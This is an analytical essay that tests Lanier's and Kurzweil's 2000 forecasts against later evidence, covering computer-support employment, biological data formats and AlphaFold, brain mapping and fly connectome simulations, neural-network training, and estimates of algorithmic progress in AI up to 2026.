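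The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts the people who work on software for a living. The figures below are rounded, and the bureau has changed some of its categories since 2000, so small differences mean little.

| Occupation in the United States | 2000 | Share of employees | 2023 | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer support specialists | 520,000 | 0.4% | 840,000 | 0.6% |
| Programmers and software developers | 1.2 million | 0.9% | 1.8 million | 1.2% |
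| All computer and mathematical occupations | 2.9 million | 2.3% | 5.2 million | 3.4% |

Lanier was right about the direction, since all three shares grew. But support specialists are still fewer than one employee in 150. At the rate of growth in the table, they would take about three centuries to make up nearly the whole workforce.

American companies have also moved a lot of support work abroad, and the Philippines has perhaps come closest to what Lanier described. Its call-centre and outsourcing industry employs a little under two million people, about 4% of the country's workers. Many of them handle bank accounts and hotel bookings rather than broken software.

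Lanier wrongly assumed that maintenance grows in step with computation. At his own rate of one doubling every eighteen months, computing power per dollar would have grown about 40,000-fold between 2000 and 2023, while the number of American support specialists rose by about 60%. Even if hardware improved much more slowly, each specialist must now look after far more computation. One reason is that the same repair works on every identical machine. At a company with a hundred thousand servers, an engineer can write one update and a program installs it on all of them. This takes very few people, though it also means that one bad update can stop thousands of businesses at once.

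The official counts include people whose job is to fix computers, but they leave out other work that Lanier cared about, such as an accountant spending a morning trying to make a printer work or a daughter looking after her parents' phones. Most of this work is unpaid, and it may well take more hours than the professionals put in, but it is still far from consuming almost everyone's efforts.

AI is now likely to reduce the share of support staff. Most helpdesk requests are routine, and a language model can answer many of them at any hour. In early 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. A year later Klarna was recruiting people again because its service had got worse. So AI may take over the easy questions first and leave fewer people to handle the hard ones.

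Looking after computers is also among the work that AI agents do best. At OpenAI, according to EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Lanier imagined people tending machines because the machines couldn't tend themselves, but agents at OpenAI can already do some of that work.

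### Data in bubbles

Lanier was more serious about his forecast that biological data would stay in isolated "bubbles". He thought the tools were so valuable that people would adapt to each one's requirements instead of making the tools fit together.

Geneticists have since run into almost exactly the problem Lanier described. Many of them keep lists of genes in Microsoft Excel, which for years automatically converted anything that looked like a date into one. A gene called SEPT2 became 2 September, and MARCH1 became 1 March. Mark Ziemann and colleagues found in 2016 that about a fifth of genomics papers with gene lists in Excel files contained these errors. In 2020 the committee that names human genes solved the problem by renaming the genes, so SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2. Microsoft added a setting to turn the conversions off in 2023, more than twenty years after Lanier complained that he couldn't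 switch off the guessing features in his copy of Office.

Researchers still spend a good deal of time reconciling data. In 2018, the consultancy PwC estimated for the European Commission that research data that others couldn't easily find, combine or reuse cost Europe at least €10.2 billion a year, mostly in wasted time and redundant storage. The figure is rough and covers every field, not only biology, but it suggests that researchers were still doing the tiring work Lanier described in 2000.

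When he wrote, he was already wrong about one important kind of biological data. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Researchers who work out a shape by experiment can deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It held about 13,000 structures in 2000 and holds well over 200,000 now. Journals generally won't publish a new structure until its discoverers have deposited it. This rule matters as much as any software because it gives busy laboratories a reason to put their data into a form that strangers can use.

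The archive later made possible AlphaFold, one of the best-known achievements of AI. Google DeepMind trained this neural network, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold also drew on public databases of sequences, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together as species evolve. In 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. If thousands of laboratories had kept their structures in their own formats, somebody would have had to collect and convert them all before training.

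The Protein Data Bank didn't escape legacy code, though. Its original file format dated from the era of punched cards, with eighty characters to a line and only five digits for numbering atoms, so a structure with more than 99,999 atoms didn't fit. When biologists worked out the shape of the ribosome, the large molecular machine that builds proteins, they had to split it across several files. Lock-in delayed the switch to a more flexible format. One was available by the late 1990s, but the archive didn't make it the standard until 2014, because so many programs could read only the old one.

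The archive also still depends on its staff, who check new structures and correct the descriptions that come with them. Its success therefore isn't an example of the software Lanier thought was missing, which would bridge bubbles "on its own". Biologists avoided much of the bridging by agreeing on a common format in advance. This was fairly easy for proteins because a structure is essentially a list of atoms and their positions, and an atom's position means the same thing in every laboratory. A measurement of a gene's activity in a tumour, however, depends on the patient, the piece of tissue, how a technician prepared it and the machine. Even if two laboratories store such measurements in the same file format, someone who knows both experiments must still judge whether the numbers are comparable.

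## Has the brain been reverse-engineered?

Kurzweil didn't expect programmers to write machine intelligence by hand, so his forecast depended more on neuroscientists. In 2001 he predicted that they would model all of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and he wrote that the project's feasibility had "already been clearly demonstrated". In a 2006 debate at MIT, published as *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, he brought the date forward. He said researchers had modelled about 20 regions and would model the rest within twenty years, which means by the end of 2026.

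If "several hundred" means 300, the number of modeled regions would have to double about every five years to grow from 20 to 300 in twenty years. Whether anyone has achieved this depends on what counts as a model.

"Reverse-engineering" the brain can mean producing a wiring map of which neurons connect to which, building a model that reproduces the brain's activity, or finding an algorithm that engineers can reuse. Researchers can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Kurzweil predicted that researchers would build models of the brain's activity, but AI needed only the algorithms.

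*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, which is a stricter standard. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. Kurzweil's plan to copy each region's function fell somewhere between the two.

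### From the auditory pathway to the mobile phone

Lloyd Watts, whose models of hearing were Kurzweil's chief example, began studying the auditory pathway in 1989 as a doctoral student at Caltech, according to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008). In 2000 he founded a company, Audience, to sell what he had learned. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (2007), Watts wrote that eight leading neuroscientists had helped with the underlying research. He estimated that a realistic model of the whole human pathway might be complete between 2015 and 2020.

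Kurzweil had emphasised speech recognition, and he said in 2006 that models of the auditory cortex had given it "a big jump in performance". The company Audience worked on speech recognition in noisy places from 2002 to 2004, then decided that it could make more money by cleaning up phone calls. That decision doesn't show that the earlier work had failed.

Audience's software first splits sound into its component frequencies. Engineers often do this with a standard method that produces a new result every ten milliseconds. Watts's version, modelled on the cochlea in the inner ear, updates with every audio sample, or 8,000 times a second in an ordinary phone call. The software then labels each component with properties that people also use to tell sounds apart, such as its pitch, its direction and the moment it began. It groups components with similar labels, picks out the group that belongs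 to the speaker's voice, and turns that group back into sound.

The last step has no counterpart in the brain, which doesn't need to turn what it has heard back into sound. Watts also pointed out that the brain computes with electrical spikes in slow cells, while his product used ordinary digital arithmetic on fast chips. His engineers kept the ideas that helped and ignored the rest of the biology.

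Audience sold its first chip in 2008. AppleInsider's *Apple may ditch Audience noise suppression tech in next-gen iPhone* reported that the iPhone 4 contained a separate Audience chip, and that Apple built the next version into the iPhone 4S's main processor, where it helped the voice assistant Siri understand speech. Scientific American's *Mimicking Ear Makes Mobile Calls Clear* counted about fifty phone models with Audience's technology. But in September 2012 Audience announced that Apple was unlikely to use its technology in the next iPhone, and Audience's shares lost more than half their value in after-hours trading. In 2015 the microphone maker Knowles agreed to buy Audience for about $85 million, not counting Audience's cash. By then, according to Knowles (2015), Audience's products had gone into more than 500 million devices.

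Audience's work is evidence for Kurzweil's claim that studying the brain can produce useful algorithms, but much weaker evidence for his larger forecast. Knowles bought the company in the first year of the period in which Watts had hoped to finish his model. At the time, Audience was selling voice and motion processing for phones, not a machine that could hear like a person.

### Simulating a worm, a mouse and a human

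The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to simulate. It is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after fifteen years of work in which they used coloured pens to trace neurons through printed microscope images.

OpenWorm, an open-source community project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal, from the channels that let electric charge into its cells to the movements of its body. Its virtual worm can crawl. But as Zanichelli and colleagues described it, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body and not back, so the virtual worm can't follow a smell or learn from experience. Researchers have directly measured only a small subset of the real worm's channels, and OpenWorm has to estimate the rest from other species. A newer model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some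 of its responses to sensory input, but nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation, forty years after the wiring map.

The map also leaves out some signals. Zanichelli and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't wired to.

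The Blue Brain Project, led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, aimed to build the first biologically detailed simulation of a mouse brain. The Swiss government funded it from 2005 to the end of 2024, and it employed more than 350 people over that time. The project's *Press Resources* gives a total of 70 million modelled neurons and 88 billion connections. The project declared its mission accomplished.

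The Blue Brain Project's mission was to develop methods for building a model of the mouse brain. According to the project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, the model combines what researchers know with what they can infer. Algorithms grow artificial neurons with realistic shapes, place them at realistic densities and calculate where they would connect. The result is a plausible mouse brain, but nobody has measured most of its wiring in a real mouse, and a large model isn't necessarily accurate. The project said its algorithms took more than 18 million lines of code. In 2010 Kurzweil had suggested that a million lines might be enough for a human brain. The comparison is loose, since a research project's code can include much more than the finished model, but it doesn't support his estimate.

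Markram made an even more ambitious prediction for the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, saying it would simulate a human brain at the level of individual cells within ten years. Governments and institutions promised €1 billion, and the project eventually received €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a letter complaining that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. The following year the project's board removed the three-member executive committee, which included Markram, from control.

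The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. It did produce an atlas of about 200 brain structures and a detailed map of one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The map includes about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. The project's researchers also began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients, using models based on each patient's brain scans to look for where their seizures start. Such a model can help a surgeon without reproducing individual neurons. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, complained, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain".

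### How much of the brain researchers have mapped

Connectomes, or wiring maps, have improved much more clearly. Researchers cut preserved tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then proofread the traces, correcting the software's mistakes. The counts below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, the company Eon Systems and, for 2026, a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

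| Tissue | Year | Neurons | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | about 300 | about 5,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | about 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million |
| Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | about 166,000 | 35.7 million |

The piece of mouse cortex is smaller than a grain of rice but contains about ten times as many connections as the fly's entire brain. People have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

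Even a complete connectome is partly an estimate. The 2026 fly map contains more neurons than the 2024 one but fewer connections, at least partly because the software used to make it misses many of them. For one type of neuron involved in remembering smells, the 2026 map shows only about a fifth as many outgoing connections as an earlier map.

The 2026 map was published on 8 June, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. From this map, Bates and colleagues (2026) found in *Distributed control circuits across a brain and cord connectome* that a fly's motor neurons respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and that the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise these local loops.

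The largest human sample with this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104. Since a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, this is

16,000 ÷ 86,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00002%,

or about one neuron in 5.4 million. Only one in about 830 million has been through full proofreading. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that scientists would eventually scan and understand all of the brain's connections, and that "we're well down that path".

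Kurzweil usually answered that exponential progress seems negligible until near the end. If one part in 5.4 million of the brain has been mapped, that share must double between 22 and 23 times to cover the whole brain. If it doubled every year from 2024, which is the rate Kurzweil gave for brain scanning, the map would be complete in about 2047.

But the available measurements show much slower progress than the yearly doubling Kurzweil described. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish, halving about every five years over nearly forty years. The rate at which researchers can record the activity of living neurons grew about a hundredfold between 2008 and 2025, doubling about every two and a half years. Neither figure tests Kurzweil's claim exactly, because he was talking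 about human brain scanning in general.

The cost of mapping brains may fall faster now that AI does more of the tracing. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading the map another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that better software had since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of the photography. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost about $86 billion, compared with $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. For now, the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes mapping a human brain in this detail as far beyond what is technically or economically possible.

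### What a wiring map can predict

Kurzweil's argument didn't require a complete connectome if models of each region's function were good enough. But a map would be very valuable if researchers could turn it directly into a working brain, and the fruit fly is the best test so far of whether they can.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the new fly map into a simulation without training it. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage *v*, in millivolts, changes with time *t*, in milliseconds, according to

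20 d*v*/d*t* = −52 − *v* + *g*.

With no input, the voltage settles at −52. A signal from another neuron raises *g* by 0.275 for each connection between them if that neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The effect fades within a few milliseconds. When the voltage passes −45, the neuron fires and resets. At these values, about 160 excitatory connections must be active at almost the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

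Minnick and colleagues took these numbers from an earlier model of the fly's brain and didn't adjust them. They then stimulated fifteen pathways whose effects biologists already knew from experiments on real flies. Seven met every criterion set in advance. For example, sugar-sensing neurons activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and bitter-sensing neurons suppressed it. Four others worked only partly or with help, and four failed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's incoming connections.

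The failures show what the map leaves out. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump couldn't activate the neuron that controls the jumping muscle, because the map doesn't record the direct electrical link that also connects them in a real fly. The neurons that steer a walking fly work partly by reducing activity on one side of the body, so they can't have their normal effect when the simulated nervous system starts out inactive.

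The researchers also put the network into a simulated body, where it reached 95% of the sources of smell placed behind walls. When they shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether those connections excited or inhibited, it reached only 18%. This is good evidence that the measured wiring mattered.

A rule written by the researchers compared the smell on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn, so the result doesn't show that the wiring worked out where to go. The network mainly contributed a single number for how attractive the smell was. In a simpler arena with three smell sources, a fly with shuffled wiring almost never found any. When the researchers fixed the attractiveness number near its normal value, the same fly found an average of 2.55 of the three.

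The unadjusted network also handled smells badly. In a real fly, a smell activates 5–10% of the neurons that store memories of smells, but in the simulation it activated 68%. The simulated fly could learn to avoid a smell, but it learned just as well when the researchers gave the punishment signal without the smell. It associated the smell with the punishment properly only after they weakened one class of connections to 15% of its original strength. Even in a fly, then, the researchers had to know how the real brain behaves to correct the map.

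In March 2026 Eon Systems attracted much more attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean itself and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that a few of the simulated brain's outputs steered separate programs, which engineers had trained to imitate a walking fly. The company called some of the fly's visual activity "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour, and said the demonstration didn't prove that wiring alone was enough.

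In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that a realistic walk can be misleading. They connected a worm's connectome to a fly's simulated body through an artificial neural network, which they trained until the body walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can't have contained instructions for walking on six. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's own connectome as the structure of a controller, but they also trained it. Because training can make up for whatever the map lacks, we can infer much less about the map from good behaviour.

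Researchers working on flies have enough computing power but lack measurements of what the neurons do. *FPGAFly* (2026) fitted a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons onto one chip. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm, where the best recordings covered about half.

### Did neuroscience supply today's AI?

Today's AI uses ideas from the study of brains. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built networks of such units that could learn from examples. Modern neural networks still consist of units that add up weighted inputs.

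The convolutional network, which made computers good at recognising pictures, has an even clearer connection to biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge in one place, and others that responded to a similar edge anywhere within a somewhat larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial network with alternating layers based on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and others trained similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and in 2012 a much larger one won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

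Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, draws on psychologists' experiments on animals. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed methods that learn from the difference between the reward a program predicted and what then happened. In the 1990s these methods helped neuroscientists explain the activity of certain neurons in monkeys, which release the chemical dopamine and seemed to signal the same kind of difference.

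Kurzweil could also point to vision research. By his account in 2006, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio had once doubted that models of the visual cortex would help artificial vision, but had since told him that they did. Poggio's group built a successful vision system based on the visual cortex, but networks that learned from more than a million labelled photographs soon outperformed such systems.

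The argument that AI didn't borrow much from neuroscience rests on what engineers had to add. Backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights, comes from calculus, and neuroscientists still don't know whether the brain does anything equivalent. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every place in a picture, which real neurons have no obvious way of doing. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. They wanted a network that could process a whole sentence in parallel, and they didn't base it on a model of any brain region. Engineers then made these networks far more capable by training them on enormous amounts of data.

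I think the second case is stronger for the period Kurzweil was forecasting. Most of the important borrowing came from simple facts about neurons and vision that scientists had known for decades when he wrote. It is hard to name a major part of a current language model that came from the detailed models of brain regions he expected. Engineers might have found some of the older ideas without neuroscience, since statisticians were already using weighted sums, though this can't be tested.

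Kurzweil had never said that reverse-engineering the brain was the only route to human-level AI, so AI's success without a finished model of the brain doesn't contradict his forecast about AI. But he had told Lanier that there was "a specific game plan" for getting the software from the brain, and AI developers mostly didn't follow it.

To some extent, AI has helped reverse-engineer the brain, rather than the other way around. AI now does much of the tracing that produces connectomes, and Minnick and colleagues used the language model Claude to write some of the code for their simulated fly.

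## What supplied the software of AI?

AI developers got most of their software by training neural networks on data. They wrote a program that adjusts weights, ran it on enormous amounts of text, sound and pictures, and kept the resulting weights. Nobody wrote the part of the system that can translate French or find a bug. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of the techniques in modern AI only harness "a much simpler and less interpretable process", in which a program learns to predict a very large body of data, though from afar modern AI may look like older software, with a separate technique for each ability.

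### A short program and a very large file

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The training program then looks up which token actually came next and works out the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted it:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token).

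If the model gave that token a 25% chance, the loss is about 1.39. If it gave it a 50% chance, the loss is about 0.69. For each weight, the program calculates how a slight increase would change the loss, then moves the weight a little in whichever direction lowers it:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss.

The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. The same few lines of code work for French verbs, chess openings and computer programs, because everything specific to those subjects comes from the text.

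The programmer Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, a teaching version that shows how little code this takes. Its two main files, one defining the network and the other training it, have about 300 lines each and together take up roughly 30,000 bytes. This code can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. That model's 124 million weights fill about 500 million bytes at four bytes each, which makes them over 16,000 times as large as the program.

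The largest open models have had about a trillion weights since 2025, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2. At one byte per weight, the comparison becomes

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 33 million.

This exaggerates the difference, because nobody could train Kimi K2 with nanoGPT. Both depend on large libraries of ordinary code, and Moonshot also needed software to prepare the data and coordinate many processors. But even if all this came to ten million lines of 40 bytes each, the weights would still take up 2,500 times as much space as the code.

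Kurzweil had described the brain in a similar way, as a small genome that gives rise to a vastly larger set of connections. The similarity is limited, since a trillion bytes of weights don't necessarily hold a trillion bytes of useful information. But it helps explain why trained networks avoided the clashes between old pieces of code that Lanier expected to worsen as programs grew. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the same loss, so a larger network doesn't contain more old code for programmers to reconcile.

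### Speech and translation after 2000

Speech recognition and translation, the two exceptions Lanier allowed in 2000, both went on to replace written software with learned software.

The speech recognisers of 2000 were already partly learned. Given a recording, they looked for the words that made this product as large as possible:

P(sound | words) × P(words).

The first factor is the probability that somebody saying those words would produce that sound, which the program estimated from recordings using Markov models. The second is how common the words are, which it estimated by counting word sequences in a large collection of text. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound almost the same, so the first factor is similar for both. But people say "recognise speech" much more often, so the program could choose it without anyone having written a rule for that case.

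Engineers still designed much of the system by hand, including the dictionary of pronunciations and the features to measure in each sound. Neural networks gradually took over these parts. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used a deep network to estimate the first factor, and the share of words their system got wrong in recorded phone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. By 2016, another Microsoft system got 5.9% of words wrong on a similar test, about as many as professional transcribers. Many later recognisers use a single network to turn sound into text, with no separate Markov model.

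In 2000, the best-known free translator, AltaVista's Babel Fish, still relied on dictionaries and grammatical rules that people had written. Researchers at IBM had built a statistical translator around 1990, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Google switched to statistical translation during the decade after 2000 and to neural networks in 2016. In Google's own tests on several pairs of languages, the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical one. Google's Jeff Dean said in 2017 that about 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000. The 500 lines depended on a large library, but Google's engineers no longer had to maintain half a million lines specific to translation.

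These histories closely fit Lanier's complaint that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics." Speech recognition and translation improved when engineers stopped writing exact rules and let programs estimate probabilities. Lanier had found a weakness in hand-written software, but he treated it as a weakness of all software.

Kurzweil was right that self-organising methods could make a system more complex without making it more brittle, but he was less accurate about which methods would matter. Of the three he named, neural networks became the basis of modern AI, Markov models lost most of their importance, and genetic algorithms remained a specialised tool. He wrote that the brain "is not one big neural net", and expected engineers to combine methods from its hundreds of differently organised regions. A language model is much closer to one big neural net, because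 it repeats the same kind of layer dozens of times. Training on data supplied much of the specialisation that Kurzweil expected engineers to copy from the brain.

### How fast AI's algorithms improved

Lanier and Kurzweil had no common measure for comparing software with hardware. AI researchers now have one, called algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. A new method that needs half as much computation to do equally well has the same effect as doubling the hardware.

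Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 models that researchers published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of weights *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues then let each weight and each piece of data count for more each year, and looked for the yearly increase that best fitted the results. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

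AI's software improved faster than its hardware, even using Kurzweil's one-year doubling time for hardware. On this measure, Lanier was wrong about AI.

But AI companies increased their use of computation even more. Between 2014 and 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, better algorithms had the same effect as 22,000 times more computation, while computation itself grew about a millionfold. Algorithms therefore contributed roughly fourteen doublings and computation twenty. In a separate calculation, computation accounted for between 60% and 95% of the performance gains. Ho and colleagues cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed a 22,000-fold gain, and that their method couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

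A later estimate was higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*,

where *k* is how much a model gains from more computation and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. From three families of models that Meta had trained at several sizes, they estimated *k* at 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

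e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

This is a halving time of less than five months, but the estimate is very uncertain. The yearly factor could be anywhere from 1, which means no progress, to 50, depending on which of Meta's model families is used for *k*.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small networks with and without the main improvements of the period and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested cut computation by less than a factor of ten. The total was still less than a factor of a hundred when they added estimates for inventions they hadn't tested.

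Most of the missing gain came from two changes that help more as models get bigger. One was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. A transformer needed about an eighth of the computation an LSTM did to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder level. The other change was a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data.

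Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computation that companies used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer supplied a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain when measured in doublings. The largest network in their experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on extending the curves a very long way.

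If they are right, AI's software depended on its hardware, so it makes little sense to ask whether one kept up with the other as though they were independent. A company with a small computer in 2017 would have gained little from the transformer, but it became far more valuable as companies trained larger models, without anybody improving it. This is nearly the opposite of Lanier's "reverse Moore's law", in which software wastes whatever the hardware gains.

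The measured rate also depends on how often somebody measures it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, as many as it used in 2025, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, a gain of only 2.5 times. Davidson guessed that companies compare their algorithms every few months, so growing scale inflates their figures only slightly. It could inflate a comparison between 2012 and 2023 much more.

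Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For the 2025 collection, researchers had trained a program to predict which pages would be useful.

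The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9 times a year. This is considerably slower than either estimate above, as we would expect for small models from Gundlach and colleagues' results. Patel and Han warned that large models may benefit less from carefully selected data. They also thought efficiency understated the value of better training methods, which mainly let engineers train much larger models without the process breaking down.

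### Better algorithms, cheaper chips and more money

The computation used to train AI has grown because chips have become cheaper and companies have spent more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the growth in training computation for the largest models at about five times a year. If chips improved at the rate Lanier assumed in 2000, they would contribute a factor of 1.6 a year, and the remaining factor of about 3.1 would come from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. The table compares these rates with the estimates of algorithmic progress and with Kurzweil's figure for programmers.

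| What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train the largest models | 5 times | 5 months |
| Part due to cheaper chips, at Lanier's rate | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Part due to more chips and longer training | 3.1 times | 7 months |
| Algorithmic progress, 2024 estimate | 2.7 times | 8 months |
| Algorithmic progress, 2025 estimate | 6 times | 5 months |
| Programmers' productivity, according to Kurzweil | 1.12 times | 6 years |

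Moore's law is therefore one of the smaller contributors. In 2000 Lanier and Kurzweil talked mostly about what a fixed sum of money would buy, and neither gave much attention to the possibility that companies would spend many times more.

The last row measures something different from the rows above it. Algorithmic progress is about how much computation a result requires, while Kurzweil's six-year figure was about how much work a team of programmers gets done. A company could double the efficiency of its algorithms by hiring ten times as many researchers, without each one becoming more productive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' headcount has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Fast algorithmic progress shows that AI's software improved quickly, but it doesn't support Kurzweil's claim about programmers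 or show that ordinary software, such as word processors, became more reliable.

Researchers still disagree about whether algorithms or computation mattered more. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances by the best models mainly to computation, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers. It also finds that the computation needed for more modest abilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. A company therefore needed more chips to build the world's best model, but could match earlier models far more cheaply.

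Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave algorithms more of the credit, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to Kaplan. Outside studies have to estimate how much computation each company used, and if their estimates are too high, they attribute to computation some gains that came from algorithms. Kaplan had the real figures for Anthropic's models, so his account deserves more weight for recent years, at least for that company.

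### The jump in 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published scores for how well thirteen of OpenAI's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. The scores describe the models after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text. They are given as log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

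In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year.

OpenAI's models became much more capable over three years in which its software seemed to improve very little before taking off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came after pretraining, particularly from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compared GPT-4o with o3, a later OpenAI model that works through a problem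 at length before answering. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Kaplan also stressed that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

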